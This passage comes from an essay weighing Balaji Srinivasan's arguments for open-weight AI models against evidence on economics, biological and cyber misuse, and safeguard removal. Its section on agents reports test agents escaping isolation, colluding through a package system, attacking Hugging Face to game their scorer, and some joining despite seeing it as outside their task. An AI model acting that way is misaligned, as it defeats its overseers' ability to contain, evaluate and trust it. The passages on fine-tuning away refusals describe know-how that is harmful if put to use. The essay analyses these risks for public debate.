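Ball also made a more basic objection in his 17 July post. "Open-weight models are inherently decelerationist," he wrote, because they discourage investment in AI. If they came to dominate, he thought, private companies would stop paying for new models and the state would provide AI as a public utility. He called this "full AI communism" and "a dystopian hellscape". He added that while he was in government, supposed champions of fast progress had lobbied him for a federally funded data center, at a cost of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that startups could train models cheaply and give them away.

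Training an open frontier model costs about $200 million, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). A company that makes $5 per million tokens (words or parts of words), after paying to run the model, must sell 40 trillion tokens to recover that cost. If competitors host a free model and push the margin down to 50 cents, the company must sell 400 trillion, and it has only a few months before a newer model replaces its own.

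Ball works for a company that open models threaten, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that he misunderstands how markets create value. But Lambert, whose publication signed the letter supporting open weights, thinks Ball is right about investment. He doesn't mind, because he thinks slower progress at the leading labs gives everyone more time to deal with new capabilities, and cheaper models spread the benefits more widely. He still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the world's most valuable companies.

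Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, gives a reason to think they will survive. Even a free model costs money every time it answers a question. If producing a dollar's worth of answers costs 50 cents, then $100 million of sales costs $50 million, whoever trained the model. So competitors can't push the price to zero, and a company that runs its models more efficiently can still make money.

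Ball's fear of the state has some basis, though. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the labs into public institutions if investors abandon them, and cites free Chinese and open-source models as one reason they might fail. The signatories of the July letter wanted policymakers to expand access to computing power and invest in shared training data and tools. That is far short of nationalization, but it would still mean relying on government support.

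Srinivasan proposed private funding instead. He was counting on crypto billionaires, and he also told Labenz in 2023 that a successful civilization would be "capable of crowdfunding and operating its own AI." A million people could fund a $200 million model by giving $200 each, which is less than many already spend on a year's subscription to a closed model. But unlike a subscription service, an open model is available to people who haven't paid, and the million contributors would need to pay again for the next model.

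## Does he answer the worry that open models help people do harm?

Like Srinivasan, people who worry about open models start from the fact that nobody can take back a published file. If someone uses a closed model to plan an attack, its developer can ban them, repair the safeguard that failed or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these options permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, released in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute.

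Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open model. A model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, so anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack the skill or the motive to do this, but raises concern about the few who have both. Some open models have few safeguards to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, hacking tasks and biology tasks that could help with either medicine or weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US government's AI testing center, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison.

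In some fields, attacking may also be easier than defending. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in late July 2026 that he feared this was true of biology. He argued that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while protecting people from it would take years even if everything went well.

Srinivasan's answers come mostly from his December 2023 conversation with Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, when models were much weaker. His 2025 essay, *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, doesn't discuss biological weapons or hacking. In it, he writes that killer AI already exists in the form of drones, which every country is pursuing, and that nobody needs to worry about chatbots. The published summary of a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification*, a long interview from April 2026, covers business and automation and doesn't mention misuse.

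### Does everyone having a copy cancel out the advantage?

Srinivasan's claim that nobody has an advantage if everybody has a copy makes sense for rivals. If two companies use the same model to write software, it gives neither an advantage over the other. But someone who wants to start an epidemic isn't competing with anyone, and other people are no safer for having the same model.

His argument works better for hacking, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the person who needs to fix it. The programmer antirez, who created the widely used database Redis, says that volunteers who maintain open-source software are already missing bugs because they can't get the best closed models.

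How far open models lag behind closed ones matters, though. AISI tested open models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the long attack as those released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months, using the newer GLM-5.3.

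The gap may be larger for the hardest attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on a test of how far a model can get in exploiting software flaws. But Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the best comparison models did so in 20 on average, TechInformed reported.

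During these months, companies with access to the best closed models can look for flaws and fix them before anyone can download a model with the same abilities and no safeguards. Defenders would lose this head start if everyone got the model on the same day.

Even a fix can help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Srinivasan now seems to think that attackers have an advantage in hacking. In 2026 he argued for keeping data out of the cloud because an attacker has to succeed only once. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that equal access leaves nobody with an advantage.

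### "Just a search engine"

Srinivasan told Labenz that the dumbest AI posts he had seen were from people shocked that a chatbot had told them how to make a nerve gas. "That's just a search engine," he said. If the same information is already online, a model that repeats it adds very little.

Researchers have since tested this by comparing people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. The difference in their results is called uplift.

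*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resembled making a virus. Half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

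So Srinivasan was nearly right about those models and those tasks. But so few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a moderate effect. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made them less likely to succeed, to 2.62.

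The results were very different when people worked only on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests experts had also taken. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests the novices weren't getting all the help available. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

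A search engine doesn't usually help a novice beat an expert. The two studies are consistent if AI is much better at supplying knowledge than at teaching hands-on skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Srinivasan's own view of AI as amplified intelligence implies the same for people with bad intentions.

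Both studies used models from 2025. Open models that fit on a good laptop now roughly match that year's strong closed models on general tests, so people may already be able to download a model that gives as much help as those Hong and colleagues tested. The larger open models are well past that level.

### Can the immune system cope?

When Srinivasan discussed the idea that AI could help someone make a new virus, he said humans had evolved to fight viruses off. He allowed that someone might make a "super virus", but thought the immune system was very good at defending against viruses.

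It is, for most people most of the time. But a virus doesn't need to beat most immune systems to cause a catastrophe. If it infected everyone in the world and killed 1% of them, the immune system would have worked 99% of the time:

8 billion people × 1% = 80 million deaths

Srinivasan gave a counterexample himself later in the conversation, when he blamed the American and Chinese governments for killing millions of people with a new pathogen, meaning the virus that causes COVID-19. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, but it did kill millions of people despite their immune systems.

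### Are governments the real danger?

He used COVID-19 to argue that governments are the most likely makers of dangerous pathogens, so asking them to protect people from AI is like asking a fox to guard a henhouse. He gets some support from a figure Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*: the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by people outside governments is zero.

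But that record dates from a time when most people who wanted to use biological weapons weren't good at it. Srinivasan mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people in a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, as an example of a threat that societies know how to handle. The cult had also tried to use biological weapons and failed, despite having plenty of money and scientifically trained members. If it failed because it lacked skill, a tool that supplies skill could help a similar group succeed.

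A simple calculation shows why. Suppose 20 groups try to start an epidemic in a decade, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding. Nobody knows the real numbers, but with these ones:

- Without AI: 20 × 1% = 0.2 successful attacks per decade
- If AI makes success four times as likely: 20 × 4% = 0.8
- If twice as many groups also decide to try: 40 × 4% = 1.6

Successful attacks go from one every 50 years to one about every six years. Forecasters who studied the laboratory trial expected a smaller effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

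### A laboratory in every home

In reply to the argument about governments, Labenz accepted that COVID-19 might well have come from gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen to study how it could become more dangerous. But he said the alternative to a few government laboratories can't be to send a gain-of-function kit to every home in the world and hope that people find something useful. He thought open AI was starting to look like this.

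Srinivasan agreed that one option being bad doesn't make another one good, and said he might have to go as far as "option G" to find a good one. Then he returned to the American government, which he called incompetent and malicious, and argued that it was losing the power to make other countries follow its rules. Other countries were already paying for their own AI, so proliferation was happening anyway.

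This reasonably answers whether Washington should be in charge, but it doesn't address whether the kits are safe to send. A bad regulator doesn't make a pathogen less dangerous. If nobody can stop proliferation, that is a reason to prepare for the harm rather than welcome it. Srinivasan never said what option G was.

The analogy does exaggerate what an open model provides. Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers a fully equipped laboratory as well as AI, and about 95% still failed. A model is more like a patient tutor than a laboratory. But models are getting better at teaching, and someone who wants to do harm may already have a laboratory.

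### Can people disable a model they have copies of?

Srinivasan's most original answer was his conjecture that "open weights means safety". Anyone with a model's weights can search for adversarial inputs, which are designed to make the model fail. He compared them to magic words that make a monster power down. If every open model has such inputs, none is all-powerful.

Labenz had given him the example of KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers at FAR AI found a way to beat it with a strategy that the program failed to anticipate but a good human player would have defeated. When KataGo's developers trained it to resist, researchers found new strategies that still worked. So even a very strong AI can have a weakness that is hard to remove, and having a copy to practice on makes it easier to find.

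But the researchers could beat KataGo only because they were playing against it. If someone runs a model at home and asks it for help with a weapon, nobody else can type in the words that would make that copy fail, and making another copy fail doesn't affect it.

The idea could help against an AI that has to interact with its target. If an attacker sends an open model to break into a company's network, the company could leave text there to confuse the model. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so one defender's discovery could protect many others, at least until the attacker retrains the model or switches to another.

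Srinivasan also told Labenz that developers could probably make models less vulnerable, which would weaken this defense. The same searching can also help attackers find inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that people may use open models to find flaws in similar closed ones.

### Who or what does the harm?

Srinivasan's favorite question was "What's the actuator?", meaning the thing that physically hurts someone. He saw only two possibilities, a person acting on an AI's advice or a drone the AI controlled. He called the first an ordinary terrorist threat. The second would need huge numbers of connected robots that didn't exist yet, and he expected private keys to stop any one AI from controlling them all.

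This argument responds to people who fear that AI will act on its own. It doesn't address misuse, where someone already wants to do harm and the question is how much more harm AI lets them do.

He also assumed that a human directs what the AI does. In the 2025 essay he wrote that current agents couldn't set complex goals. A July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, makes that assumption much harder to believe.

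OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found each other through a system for installing software and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could trick it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Some joined the attack despite identifying it as outside their task.

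People launched the agents and gave them their original tasks, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Srinivasan had argued that an AI would struggle to command people, because people have their own interests and can refuse. He didn't consider that it might recruit other AIs. Some of the agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI, which they said was often unreliable, to read the records. They also missed a small part of the agents' activity. But the basic facts don't depend on fine details of interpretation.

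The attack involved no robots and no known injuries, so Srinivasan could say that it lacked an actuator in his sense. A better point for his side is that it began in a closed laboratory, with models whose weights OpenAI had not published, so a ban on open models would not have prevented it. But OpenAI had records to show the investigators. If someone ran a similar group of agents on their own computers, investigators might have no records to examine.

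Srinivasan's other reason for calm was that "the off switch exists". He told Labenz that Apple, Google and Microsoft could send an update to a billion devices and kill a rogue AI. This off switch depends on a few companies having power over everyone's computers, which is the kind of power he wants open models to help people escape. The update also wouldn't stop someone who refused to install it because they wanted to keep the AI running.

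### What would the critics do instead?

Amodei doesn't want to ban open models. He wrote in Anthropic's July statement that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be required to undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He thinks China would need to take part and might agree to, because it doesn't want AI-made biological weapons either.

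This is close to the "software FDA" that Srinivasan warned about, and Amodei has a financial interest in it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported accusations that Anthropic was using safety to protect its business. Amodei admitted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said that had never been his goal.

Testing an open model properly means testing it without its safeguards. OpenAI did this with its open model gpt-oss by training it to be as dangerous as possible. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the altered model was still less capable on average than o3, a closed model OpenAI already offered. The company concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add some biological risk but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. It also warned that even small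 open models might eventually reach its "High" danger level.

Defenders of open models have good replies. Microsoft's letter points out that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Antirez thinks the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory. He also notes that one disloyal employee could leak a closed model, whereas companies test open models before publishing them, and by then similar closed models have been in use for some time. He says developers could leave certain branches of science out of the training data as models become more dangerous. That might help, but in the gpt-oss test, further training improved the model's performance in biology in particular, so an attacker might be able to restore some of the missing knowledge.

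Alexander would wait before campaigning against open models. He likes that they really belong to their users, and he thinks that a campaign now would use up political support and fail. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first successful attacks would probably be small. He thinks governments would then panic and ban open models before anything worse happened.

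He admits this could go wrong if AI improves so quickly that nobody attempts an attack in between. Another problem is the one Srinivasan's critics started with. A ban after the first attack could stop the next release, but people would still have copies of the model the attacker used.
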